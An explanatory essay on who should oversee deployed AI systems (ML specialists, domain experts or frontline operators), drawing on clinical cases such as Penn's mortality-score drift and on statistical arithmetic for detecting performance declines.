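# Who should oversee an AI system: machine-learning specialists, domain experts or frontline operators?

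## What does overseeing an AI system involve, and who could do it?

Overseeing an AI system means monitoring it and intervening to reduce harm from its use. Organisations can assign this work to several kinds of people. Machine-learning (ML) specialists build, test or monitor models and work mainly with data about many cases. Domain experts use their deep knowledge of the subject to judge standards and hard cases. Operators, such as treating doctors, airline pilots and content moderators, act on the system's output in live cases. Because these groups see different information, one can notice a fault that another misses.

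### A risk score that began to miss patients

In January 2019 the University of Pennsylvania Health System began using an algorithm that estimates, before each oncology appointment, the chance that the patient will die within 180 days. If the estimate reaches 10%, the doctor receives a prompt to consider talking with the patient about treatment preferences and the end of life. The estimate depends on recent entries in the patient's record, including laboratory results from the previous six months. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, many patients switched to remote appointments, fewer had blood tests, and the estimates dropped.

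In *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined 237,336 appointments from 2019 and 2020. Before the pandemic, the algorithm flagged 58.8% of the patients who went on to die within 180 days. Between June and December 2020 it flagged 42.3%, although overall mortality had hardly changed. They suspect that missing tests and remote appointments caused the drop. Appointments with no preceding blood test had a mean estimated risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for the rest. Healthier patients also need fewer tests, so not all of that gap is error.

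A data scientist was best placed to notice the fault first. An oncologist would have seen only that a prompt did not appear, and one more missing prompt meant little because the algorithm had missed about four in ten of the patients who died even before the pandemic. A palliative-care specialist who reviewed a batch of deaths might have wondered why so few of those patients had set off a prompt, but only if somebody had asked for such a review. A data scientist could see that the share of appointments with a high-risk rating had fallen from about 35% to 28%. According to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*, a routine technical check did expose the decline. Parikh told the outlet that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation, and that many institutions do not routinely monitor their algorithms.

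Even a specialist could have missed the fault by monitoring only two standard measures, calibration (how well predicted risks match actual ones) and overall discrimination (how well the score ranks sicker patients above healthier ones). *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), the journal version of the study, reports no marked decline in either.

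The same pandemic had the opposite effect at the University of Michigan. The hospital used a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and nurses began to report that it was producing too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the university paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. The operators noticed the problem first because they had to answer the alerts. Their reports showed that the alerts were a burden, but not that they were wrong, since even accurate alerts can disrupt a ward that is short of staff.

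### Monitoring and intervening

The fullest recent definition of oversight comes from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar in Germany. It defines oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. People can monitor single outputs or totals over weeks. To intervene, they can override the system by rejecting or replacing its output in one case, escalate a suspected failure to someone with the knowledge or authority to deal with it, or halt, retrain or redesign the system.

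Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define oversight more narrowly in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They treat the monitoring of system performance and engineering decisions as separate duties that an overseer may also hold. By that definition, the technical check at Penn would fall outside oversight, along with much of what ML specialists do. The wider definition is more useful for deciding who should oversee a system, because the narrower one settles part of that question in advance.

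Overseers also differ in their role in the decision. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human "in the loop", whose input the process needs to produce a decision, from a human "on the loop", who can change or stop a process that otherwise runs by itself. Someone who must sign off on each decision is in the loop, however routine the sign-off has become, while someone with a right of veto is on the loop. People can correct a system while it runs, through periodic reviews that affect only later decisions, or in advance by limiting what it may do. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that periodic review will become more common as AI systems act with more autonomy, because it lets people supervise more activity than they could follow live.

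To do any of this, an overseer needs information, the ability to interpret it, authority and time. Penn's oncologists lacked the information, because nothing in an ordinary clinic showed them which of the patients who died had never triggered a prompt. Interpreting the information would also take some knowledge of both statistics and cancer care, since a fall in the number of high-risk patients could mean either that the model is failing or that patients are healthier.

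Authority means being able to affect the outcome. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores what the overseer does. The power an overseer needs depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas the overseer of a tool that recommends university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider.

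An overseer who has everything else needed for the job can still fail for lack of time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of student tests. There were two exercises with 41 answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Specialists' time is scarce too. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told KFF Health News that auditing two models for fairness and reliability had taken 115 hours over eight to ten months.

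Sterz and colleagues add two personal conditions, self-control and fitting intentions. An overseer must be able to stay focused on the work and must want to reduce the risk. If the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the overseer will not meet the first condition, whatever their qualifications.

A related danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what the system did not flag, despite contrary evidence. *Toward a human-centered digital ecosystem*, a paper on systems that monitor hospital infections, uses the term "false reassurance" for when clinicians skip their own assessment because no alert has sounded. A doctor at Penn who had come to rely on the prompts would have faced the same risk.

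### Layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues distinguish a task from its oversight. In one of their examples, the task is to find bleeding in a head scan. An AI tool highlights suspect regions, and radiologists or emergency doctors make the diagnosis. They divide the oversight of that task into at least three layers.

Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-written report on a patient. Systemic oversight uses evidence from many cases to change the model, the task or the organisation, as when a system designer notices that performance is declining and retrains the model. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. A hospital compliance officer might, for example, order retraining based on patients' reports. All three kinds of oversight involve the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk,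 deciding and intervening, and people doing one kind can refer problems to those doing another. A radiologist who keeps seeing the same mistake overrides it each time and reports it, and a clinical lead may then suspend the tool for the affected conditions and inform the vendor.

The entries in this scheme are roles, and one person can hold more than one. The radiologist in the example is both a user of the tool and its real-time overseer. Different people can also hold these two roles. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who uses a chatbot for mental health support while someone else watches the exchange for signs of danger.

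The framework is a planning tool, and the evidence for it comes from planning exercises. Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring exercise revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. Gaube and colleagues did not measure whether organisations that adopt the layers have fewer failures.

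### The three groups in three fields

The layers only partly match job titles. Operators do most real-time oversight and ML specialists do much of the systemic oversight, but domain experts have no layer of their own. For example, a senior radiologist may audit last month's diagnoses, and an experienced air traffic controller may help developers trace why a predicted flight path was wrong. The table shows who typically belongs to each group.

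| Field | ML specialist | Domain expert | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Data scientist or vendor | Senior specialist or clinical safety officer | Treating clinician or nurse |
| Aviation | System engineer | Test pilot or human-factors expert | Line pilot |
| Content moderation | Classifier engineer | Policy or regional expert | Moderator |

Some of these placements are approximate. Much cockpit automation uses programmed rules rather than machine learning, so the system engineer is the nearest equivalent of an ML specialist. A clinical safety officer may spend the day on performance dashboards, which is closer to a data scientist's work than to a doctor's.

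One person can also be both domain expert and operator. A treating doctor, for example, has the medical knowledge to judge the AI's advice and also acts on it. Combining the roles saves a handover but can weaken the check. Baum and Laux point out that the value of a human check often depends on whether the person forms a judgement independently of the system or through it. A doctor who reads the AI's answer before examining the patient is no longer a fully independent judge of that answer. Baum and Laux argue that organisations should treat such double roles as a design problem.

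*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to divide the work in hospitals. An AI governance committee would track equipment, patient populations and model accuracy over time. Frontline clinicians would report both changes in local practice and predictions that clash with their judgement.

### Kinds of failure

Whether such a division works depends on what goes wrong. The following types of failure recur across the three fields:

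- Case-level error: a wrong output that someone can recognise from the facts of one case. An AI tool reports no bleeding on a head scan in which the bleeding is visible.
- Dataset shift: a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. At Penn, fewer patients had blood tests before their appointments.
- Shortcut: a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. Finlayson and colleagues mention a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner.
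- Wrong target: a model accurately predicts something other than what its users need to know. *The doctor's blind spot* retells the case of a health risk score that predicted spending instead of illness.
- Unequal accuracy between groups: the system makes more mistakes about some people than about others. Interview software transcribes applicants less accurately if English is not their first language, and their suitability scores suffer.
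- Misread context: the system misses the circumstances that give words or images their meaning. A moderation classifier removes a post that quotes a slur in order to condemn it.
- Confusion about what the system is doing: the operator has a false picture of its current state. A pilot believes that the autopilot is holding altitude when it is in a descent mode.
- Workflow failure: the output is right, but the organisation of the work keeps it from helping. A correct sepsis alert reaches a ward where nobody is free to respond.

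Dataset shift, shortcuts and unequal accuracy usually show only when someone compares many cases, and they can be very faint in any one clinic. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict hospital admission or death within 90 days. Across nearly 28 million records, the share of high-risk ratings that proved correct fell from 18.3% for 2016 scores to 14.3% for 2020 scores. Part of that fall must be because admissions and deaths became rarer. The rate of false alarms among veterans who stayed well rose only from 8.5% to 8.8%, a difference no doctor could have seen in their own patients, but the change came to an estimated 18,288 additional false alarms over the period.

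Local knowledge can also lead staff to suspect a change that doesn't shift the data. Finlayson and colleagues list a more sensitive version of the troponin test, which detects heart damage, among the changes that may upset a model. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found no shift in the data when two hospitals made that upgrade. It did find shifts at another hospital when the number of two other blood tests changed, which staff would be much less likely to notice.

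### Three oversight designs

An organisation can build its oversight around any of the three groups. In a specialist-centred design, ML specialists hold most of the knowledge about the system, and everyone else relies on their tests and warnings. In an expert-centred design, domain experts decide what counts as acceptable performance, audit samples of the output and rule on hard cases. In an operator-centred design, the person handling the live case understands the system well enough to judge each output and override it when necessary. That is a lot to expect of operators. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* observes that supervising AI requires skills that have not been central to clinical practice, such as detecting gradual changes in a system's behaviour.

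The people with authority over an AI system need not be the ones who understand it. In an air traffic control example from Gaube and colleagues, controllers and their supervisors may disable a malfunctioning system immediately and leave technical teams to find out why it failed.

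## How do specialists, domain experts and operators understand the same system differently?

Machine-learning specialists usually know how engineers built and tested the model, including what data it learned from and how they measured its errors. Domain experts know what counts as a correct answer in their subject and where their colleagues would disagree about it. Operators know when the output arrives during a working day, what else they are doing then, and what happens if they ignore it.

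### One accuracy figure, three readings

Suppose a vendor advertises a tool that finds bleeding in head scans as "96% accurate". The vendor tested it on 1,000 scans, 40 of which showed bleeding. The tool missed 10 of those 40 and raised 30 false alarms on the other scans, making 40 mistakes in total. A useless tool that never reported bleeding would also make 40 mistakes and so be 96% accurate.

An ML specialist would ask how many of the tool's errors were missed bleeds and how many were false alarms, and whether the 1,000 scans resemble the ones the hospital takes. A senior radiologist would ask who decided that 40 of the scans showed bleeding. If radiologists disagree about faint bleeds, some of the tool's apparent mistakes may be correct. The radiologist would also want to see the ten missed bleeds, because ten tiny ones matter less than ten that need surgery. An emergency doctor on a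 night shift needs to know what the tool's result means for a particular patient. Half of its alerts are false, and about one in 94 of the scans it passes as clear contains a bleed.

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) summarises an ethnographic study that found a similar split in a real workplace. Business analysts used an AI system's accuracy score to judge whether the system was good or bad, while data scientists looked at the same score for information about the types of error.

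### How people with technical training misread a system

People who know more about AI do not always interpret a system's output better. Ehsan and colleagues compared 96 American students taking an AI course with 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants watched videos of three robots fetching food for stranded space explorers. The robots made identical moves and differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons in plain English, one announced each move ("I will move right"), and one displayed a row of unlabelled numbers. These numbers were the values the software had calculated for each possible move, which show which move it rated highest but not why.

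Participants ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved another chance after failing. The robot that gave reasons ranked highest overall, and the groups did not differ significantly in their rankings of it. The groups disagreed about the other two. People without an AI background preferred the robot that announced its moves to the one with numbers on every measure except intelligence, where they had no clear preference. The AI students thought the robot with numbers was more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, even though they found it harder to understand.

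Their written comments suggest why. Many students took the numbers as evidence of a method and believed they could use them to find faults in the robot. Some people in the other group reasoned that anything so hard to follow must be clever. Both were mistaken, because all three robots ran on the same software.

Ehsan and colleagues checked that the groups were similar in age and education. This was sensible, because *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) cites earlier evidence that education affects which explanations people prefer and how much they trust a system. But the people in the AI group were students rather than working engineers, and the experiment recorded only participants' impressions, without asking them to find a fault.

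In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists and ML researchers at a large technology company a model to examine, with faults to find. The model used US census data from 1994 to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant had one of two popular tools for interpreting models. The first, a generalised additive model, can be charted directly because it calculates a separate contribution for each factor, such as age or education, and adds them up. The second, SHAP, takes a model too complicated to chart and divides the credit for each prediction among the factors.

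Kaur and colleagues built six common problems into the exercise and asked a question aimed at each. For example, they replaced the real age of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, so that predicted income jumped at 38. Only four of the 11 participants expressed any doubt about this. One said the reason was unclear but the explanation "clearly shows it... makes sense". Ten of the 11 recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, but only one noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

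In a follow-up survey of 197 people with ML experience, about half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the labels so that the least important factors appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but they were about as willing to put it into use. For each type of chart, fewer than 6% could accurately explain what the score on the axis meant. People read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's. Those who had worked with ML for longer read the charts better and were more cautious about using the model.

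Making explanations easier to read may not solve the problem. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) found that users were overconfident in conclusions that the explanations did not support. The explanations users found easiest to understand were more likely to mislead them in this way.

### Who knows what in a radiotherapy department

Knowledge of AI can vary among radiotherapy staff who work on the same patients. AI tools now outline tumours and organs on scans, and staff check outlines they would once have drawn by hand. In late 2025, Malone, Callens and colleagues gave an international group of radiotherapy staff a 22-question multiple-choice test about AI (*Quantifying the AI readiness gap*, 2026). The 528 people who finished it included 306 medical physicists, who test and approve treatment technology; 89 radiation oncologists, the doctors responsible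 for treatment; and 80 radiation therapists, who operate the machines.

The median physicist answered 16 questions correctly, the median oncologist 12 and the median therapist nine. The physicists did particularly well on validating a model, for example by setting some data aside for testing. Oncologists and therapists were strongest on problems with clinical data, such as bias, uneven quality and changes in medical practice that make a model out of date. They were weak on how training works, including the loss function, which is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. All three professions did badly on the meaning of "supervised learning", which is training on examples that people have labelled, even though oncologists and therapists supply many of those labels when they draw outlines.

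Some of these gaps matter little for oversight. An oncologist can see that an outline has missed part of a tumour without knowing what a loss function is. More seriously, most oncologists and therapists interpreted a model's prediction as a certainty rather than a probability. Malone and colleagues warn that this could lead to automation bias, since someone who thinks the system is certain has less reason to check it.

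Staff who had been qualified for 20 years scored no better than recent graduates, so clinical experience does not seem to teach people how AI works. Those who had attended workshops scored about as well as those with a degree or certificate in AI. That is encouraging for hospitals that cannot send staff back to university, although people who sign up for workshops may have known more to begin with.

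The respondents were volunteers and probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, and about 30% of those who started the test did not finish it. The ranking also depends on what the test covered. A panel of nine specialists chose questions about AI, and the oncologists would probably have outscored the physicists on an anatomy exam.

### What training labels leave out

Domain experts also have knowledge that they would struggle to put into an exam. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months observing 23 managers in an American hospital's radiology department as they evaluated five AI tools. Most of these managers still read scans every day or week, so they were both domain experts and operators.

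All five tools came with impressive performance figures. One that estimated the age of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand scored 0.989 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect. But when the managers tried the tools on their own hospital's cases, all five disappointed them. The tool for outlining brain tumours included half the scalp in its outline and left out important parts of the tumour.

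The managers began to question the "ground truth", which MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* defines as the supposedly correct answers that developers use to train a model and measure its accuracy. For many medical tools, these answers are radiologists' opinions. The managers discovered that the radiologists who labelled cases for a breast cancer detection tool had looked only at the current image. In ordinary practice, radiologists compare it with the patient's earlier images, and their profession considers it malpractice not to. The developers had left out the earlier images on purpose so that the software and the radiologists would have the same information, which made the comparison fair but tested the radiologists on a task they would never do at work.

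Lebovitz and colleagues call the recorded answer "know-what" and the skilled practice that produces a good answer "know-how". A radiologist's know-how includes comparing old images, considering the patient's history and deciding which of several professional standards to apply. Someone who checks a model only against its labels cannot see that this know-how is missing, because the model may reproduce the labels very well. The problem is much like choosing the wrong target, since the model predicts what a radiologist would say about an isolated image, while the hospital needs to know what is wrong with the patient.

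But know-how is fallible. When the managers examined the brain-tumour outlines their own hospital had produced for the trial, they found patchy areas and could not agree on how to draw the borders. They also did not know how consistently their colleagues judged bone age. The tool was clearly wrong about the scalp, but some of the other disappointing results may reflect disagreement between experts rather than errors by the tools, and there is no way to tell from the study which.

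The managers nevertheless decided to explore three of the five tools further. One tool moved urgent chest X-rays up the queue, and the managers were willing to tolerate some errors from it because radiologists would still examine the images. They also kept considering the brain-tumour tool because the existing way of measuring tumours was so poor. Accuracy figures alone could not have settled either decision, because both depended on how the department would use the output and what it would do without the tool.

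ML specialists can find it difficult to learn this know-how by asking the experts. Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, in *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, followed AI developers at a large fashion company for four years. The developers needed help from people such as store managers and supply-chain staff, but had no power to demand it. Experts asked for such help may be unable to put their skills into words, or may keep quiet because they fear that the software will replace them.

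Narayanan and colleagues compared two projects by the same developers, one of which successfully drew out the experts' knowledge. This worked better when responsibilities were clear, the task was central to the experts' jobs and different people did it in much the same way. Radiologists who outline tumours to different standards would not meet the last condition. Some organisations address the difficulty by having doctors and ML researchers audit a model together, or by employing people who can translate between the groups.

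### Would better explanations remove the differences?

If an AI system came with good enough explanations, perhaps everyone could understand it equally well. But each group has a different job to do, and so needs answers to different questions. For the head-scan tool, they might look like this:

| Group | Main question | Information that would help |
|---|---|---|
| ML specialist | Does the model rely on real signs of bleeding at every hospital and for every group of patients? | Error rates by scanner, hospital and patient group |
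| Domain expert | Do its answers meet professional standards, including in rare and difficult cases? | How radiologists labelled the scans, and a sample of the tool's mistakes |
| Operator | Should I act on this output for this patient? | How often such an alert is right, and what the tool tends to miss |

A review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a similar divide. AI experts often want to trace how a model reached its output, while clinicians want help making decisions and keeping patients safe.

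Developers can also misjudge what will persuade the people who use their systems. *What is Interpretable?* (2018) asked 14 doctors how confident they were in a decision-support system after seeing various pieces of evidence about it. It also asked 30 computer scientists with ML backgrounds to predict the average doctor's answers. Their predictions differed from the doctors' answers, and extra evidence did not always make the doctors more confident.

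A useful explanation would raise doctors' confidence when the system is right and lower it when the system is wrong. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of medical-imaging AI. Many of these explanations were attributions, which show what most influenced the output, for instance by colouring part of a scan. Studies often linked attributions to clinicians having better opinions of the system, but the effect on decisions and on automation bias was less clear. Explanations that used comparable examples or familiar medical concepts looked more promising, and several studies found improvements in objective measures as well as in opinions. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence as a whole "methodologically fragile", and they treated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

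A coloured scan could reassure a doctor without helping to catch an error. The colour shows which area the tool responded to, but not whether it interpreted that area correctly. If the tool has missed a bleed, it may not highlight the place where the doctor ought to look. In a randomised study in *JAMA*, explanations did not protect clinicians from the errors of deliberately biased models.

Operators may get more help from information about where a system is likely to fail. Ehsan and colleagues give the example of a loan officer in South Asia whose software was trained on North American data. An officer who knew this might override the software's rejection of a wealthy farmer whose income comes from sources missing from the data. The warning depends on an ML specialist's knowledge of the training data, and the override depends on the officer's knowledge of local farmers. Ehsan and colleagues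 did not test the idea, but it doesn't require either person to learn the other's job.

### Knowing less and knowing something else

Therapists know less about AI than physicists in some respects, but their lower scores in radiotherapy don't mean that they understand it worse in every respect. A short course could correct some mistakes, such as taking a prediction for a certainty. But a therapist who notices that the tool's outlines are worse when patients lie in an unusual position would know something that a physicist might not, however well the physicist understood the model. To use what only one group knows, an organisation has to give that group a way to report it and someone who will act on the report.

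None of the group comparisons measured how often each group catches a system's failures in real use. The robot experiment collected rankings, the radiotherapy survey tested knowledge, and the hospital study recorded how managers reached their decisions. Kaur and colleagues came closest, but their participants had a question pointing to each problem. Even with these questions, the participants overlooked more than half of the problems. A data scientist monitoring a live model has more time but no questions pointing to the problems.

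## How much can each overseer detect from the cases they see?

What an overseer can detect depends partly on how many cases they see and what evidence they have about each one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, offers a way to estimate these limits. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check AI outputs. An error by the AI is the signal, and the overseer must decide whether to report it. Three quantities describe how well this works:

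- Hit rate: the share of the AI's errors that the overseer flags.
- False-alarm rate: the share of the AI's correct outputs that the overseer flags.
- Base rate: the share of all outputs that are wrong.

Langer and colleagues distinguish between how well overseers can tell errors from correct outputs and how readily they report an error on a given amount of evidence. Overseers can catch a larger share of errors just by becoming more suspicious, but they will also raise more false alarms.

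The same reasoning applies to detecting whether a model has got worse. The decline is the signal, and each case adds a little evidence about whether it has happened.

### Illustration: a model that begins to miss more

Suppose a tool for finding bleeding in head scans used to detect 90% of bleeds, a percentage known as its sensitivity, but detects only 75% after the hospital changes its scanners. An unlucky run of cases can look like a decline, so anyone checking the tool has to choose how much risk of a mistake to accept. A common choice is a 5% chance of reporting a decline when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting a real decline of the expected size (the test's power). The test is one-sided because only a fall in sensitivity would count as a failure.

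NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of cases, n:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the old sensitivity, p₁ is the new one, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. For a fall from 0.90 to 0.75, the first term in the inner brackets is 1.645 × 0.300 = 0.494 and the second is 0.842 × 0.433 = 0.365. Their sum is 0.858, which gives 5.72 when divided by 0.15. Squaring that gives 32.7.

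The checker therefore needs about 33 scans that actually showed bleeding. The tool would miss about three of them if it still worked as before and about eight if its performance had declined, so the checker would raise the alarm at seven misses. This calculation uses the normal curve, which is only approximate with so few cases. An exact calculation gives this rule a 75% chance of detecting the decline, and the handbook's correction raises the number of scans needed to 40.

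The table shows how long it would take to collect the uncorrected number of cases. It also covers a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, which would take 253 cases to detect.

| Who is checking | Bleeds seen per month | Time to detect a fall to 75% | Time to detect a fall to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 2 | Over 16 months | Over 10 years |
| The whole hospital | 200 | About 5 days | About 5½ weeks |
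| The hospital, for a group with 5% of the cases | 10 | Over 3 months | Over 2 years |

The hospital's 200 cases are the combined cases of 100 such doctors. Its advantage comes from putting them together, which takes some organisation but no special knowledge of AI. Detecting a decline in one group of patients takes longer, and somebody has to look at that group separately, because average performance can hide a decline in a subgroup (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*). But someone who tests 20 groups, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, should expect one false alarm even if nothing has changed.

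A doctor looking back after six months would have 12 bleeds to judge from. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5%, the doctor would have to wait for at least four misses. A tool that had declined to 75% would produce that many only 35% of the time. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) recommends treating a test that finds nothing as uninformative if its power is below 80%. By that standard, a hospital learns very little when none of its doctors notices a decline.

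Very large changes are an exception. If the tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 30%, a single doctor could notice after a handful of cases, within a couple of months. The nurses at Michigan could recognise the surge in sepsis alerts because that change was also very large.

### When outcomes arrive late or never

The hospital can detect the decline in five days only if it promptly finds out which scans showed bleeding. Dolin and colleagues note that true outcomes are often delayed, costly or unavailable. Penn could need six months to find out whether one of its mortality predictions was right.

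Some outcomes never become known because of how people act on the prediction. For example, a lender may learn the outcome only for the applicants it accepts (*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, 2026). Similarly, a hospital that double-checks only the scans its tool flagged will not find the bleeds the tool missed, however many scans it checks. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes a harder case, predicting recovery after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support because the outlook seems poor, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered.

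When the true outcomes are missing, ML specialists can monitor the model's outputs. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes comparing recent outputs with those from an earlier period. General measures of the computer system's health are no substitute, because a model's performance can decline while processor and memory use stay normal, as Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) observe in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*.

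Watching the outputs can reveal a change very quickly. By the formula above, about 276 appointments would be enough to detect the fall in Penn's high-risk ratings from 35% to 28%, and the study by Parikh and colleagues covered more than 300 on an average day. The real number would be higher, because the formula treats every appointment as independent and the same patients kept coming back. An oncologist with 60 appointments a week would reach 276 in about five weeks, but would have to keep count of the high-risk ratings.

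A model's outputs may change because the patients are different, not because the model is failing, so Dolin and colleagues propose separate tests of whether the data have shifted and whether performance has fallen by more than an acceptable amount. The performance test still needs true outcomes. Domain experts can supply some of these by examining a random sample of cases, but this is slow when the condition is rare. If 4% of scans show bleeding, a radiologist would have to read about 825 scans to find 33 bleeds.

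An operator with independent evidence can catch a single miss immediately. For example, a doctor who sees blood on a scan that the tool marked as clear can treat the patient without knowing the tool's sensitivity. But the doctor learns almost nothing from one miss about whether the tool's performance has declined.

Some outputs can't be checked this way. If a model gives a patient a 5% risk of dying within six months, neither the patient's death nor their survival shows that the estimate was wrong. Only the outcomes of a large group of patients with similar estimates can show that.

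### Illustration: an overseer with a free override

Suppose that an AI system answers yes or no and is wrong in 4% of cases. Its overseer flags 70% of its errors and 10% of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases:

- The system makes 40 errors, and the overseer flags 28 of them.
- The system gives 960 correct outputs, and the overseer flags 96 of them.
- The overseer raises 124 flags in total, of which 28, or about 23%, are right.

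An overseer who overrides the system at every flag will correct 28 errors and spoil 96 correct outputs, raising the number of wrong answers from 40 to 108. With these hit and false-alarm rates, overriding at every flag reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than 12.5% of the time. The more accurate the system, the less often a flag is right, which is a particular difficulty with systems that outperform their reviewers. If the system were wrong in only 1% of cases, about 7% of the flags would be right.

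The 124 flagged cases still contain 70% of the errors, so a second person could examine those instead of all 1,000. Where there is time, operators should be able to send any case they doubt for a second look, but they may need stronger evidence before replacing the output on their own.

When there is no time for a second look, whether to override depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. In this example, overriding at every flag does more good than harm if an uncorrected error is more than about 3.4 times as harmful as a spoiled correct output. It can therefore make sense to let an operator stop a machine on slight suspicion if stopping is safe. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best threshold for acting in general depends on the base rate, the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart, and the harms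 and benefits of each result.

An organisation could also tell the overseer to be more suspicious, but a larger share of the flags would then be wrong. In the standard version of the theory, an overseer of the same ability who caught 90% of the errors would also flag 30% of the correct outputs, and only 11% of the flags would be right. One who flagged outputs less readily and caught half of the errors would flag about 3.5% of the correct outputs, and 37% of the flags would be right.

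Real overseers may find it hard to tell good advice from bad. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from 10 datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person's first judgement, people rejected its advice in 80% of the cases where it was wrong and 66% of the cases where it was right. Correct disagreements were more common than incorrect ones, so fewer than half of these rejections were justified.

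Berger and colleagues compared this with an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. The arrangement with a second person was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but worse at stopping the AI's errors. When the first person had correctly disagreed with the AI, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. An organisation that mainly wants more correct decisions might choose this arrangement, while one that fears a particular kind of AI error might not.

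The 70% hit rate in the illustration is an assumption, and doctors' measured rates vary from task to task. Hit rates also tend to fall when errors are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. The students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells when only 10% of the images showed them, and a smaller share when such cells were more common. In a separate field experiment, workers who labelled cell images missed fewer targets when half of their practice images contained one, even though only 20% of the real images did. Overseers of a reliable AI system might also benefit from practising on a set of cases with many errors.

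Organisations also need to measure false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as overseers of other AI work and found that a detailed record of how the work was done made them more suspicious. Among 1,000 items, half of them flawed, overseers given the record would catch seven more errors but raise about 105 more false alarms. Human overseers may react differently, but the recommended check would suit them too. The check is to include some work already known to be correct and count how often the overseer rejects it.

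### Illustration: adding a second reviewer

Suppose that one reviewer misses 40% of an AI system's errors and another misses 50%, and that a flag from either is enough to stop an output. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% of the errors. If they tend to miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds less. For a correlation r between their misses, the share that both miss is:

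a × b + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Here a and b are the two miss rates. With a correlation of 0.5, the share that both reviewers miss is 0.20 + 0.5 × √(0.24 × 0.25), or about 32%. Adding the second reviewer therefore cuts the better reviewer's miss rate of 40% by only about a fifth, whereas it would halve it to 20% if their misses were uncorrelated.

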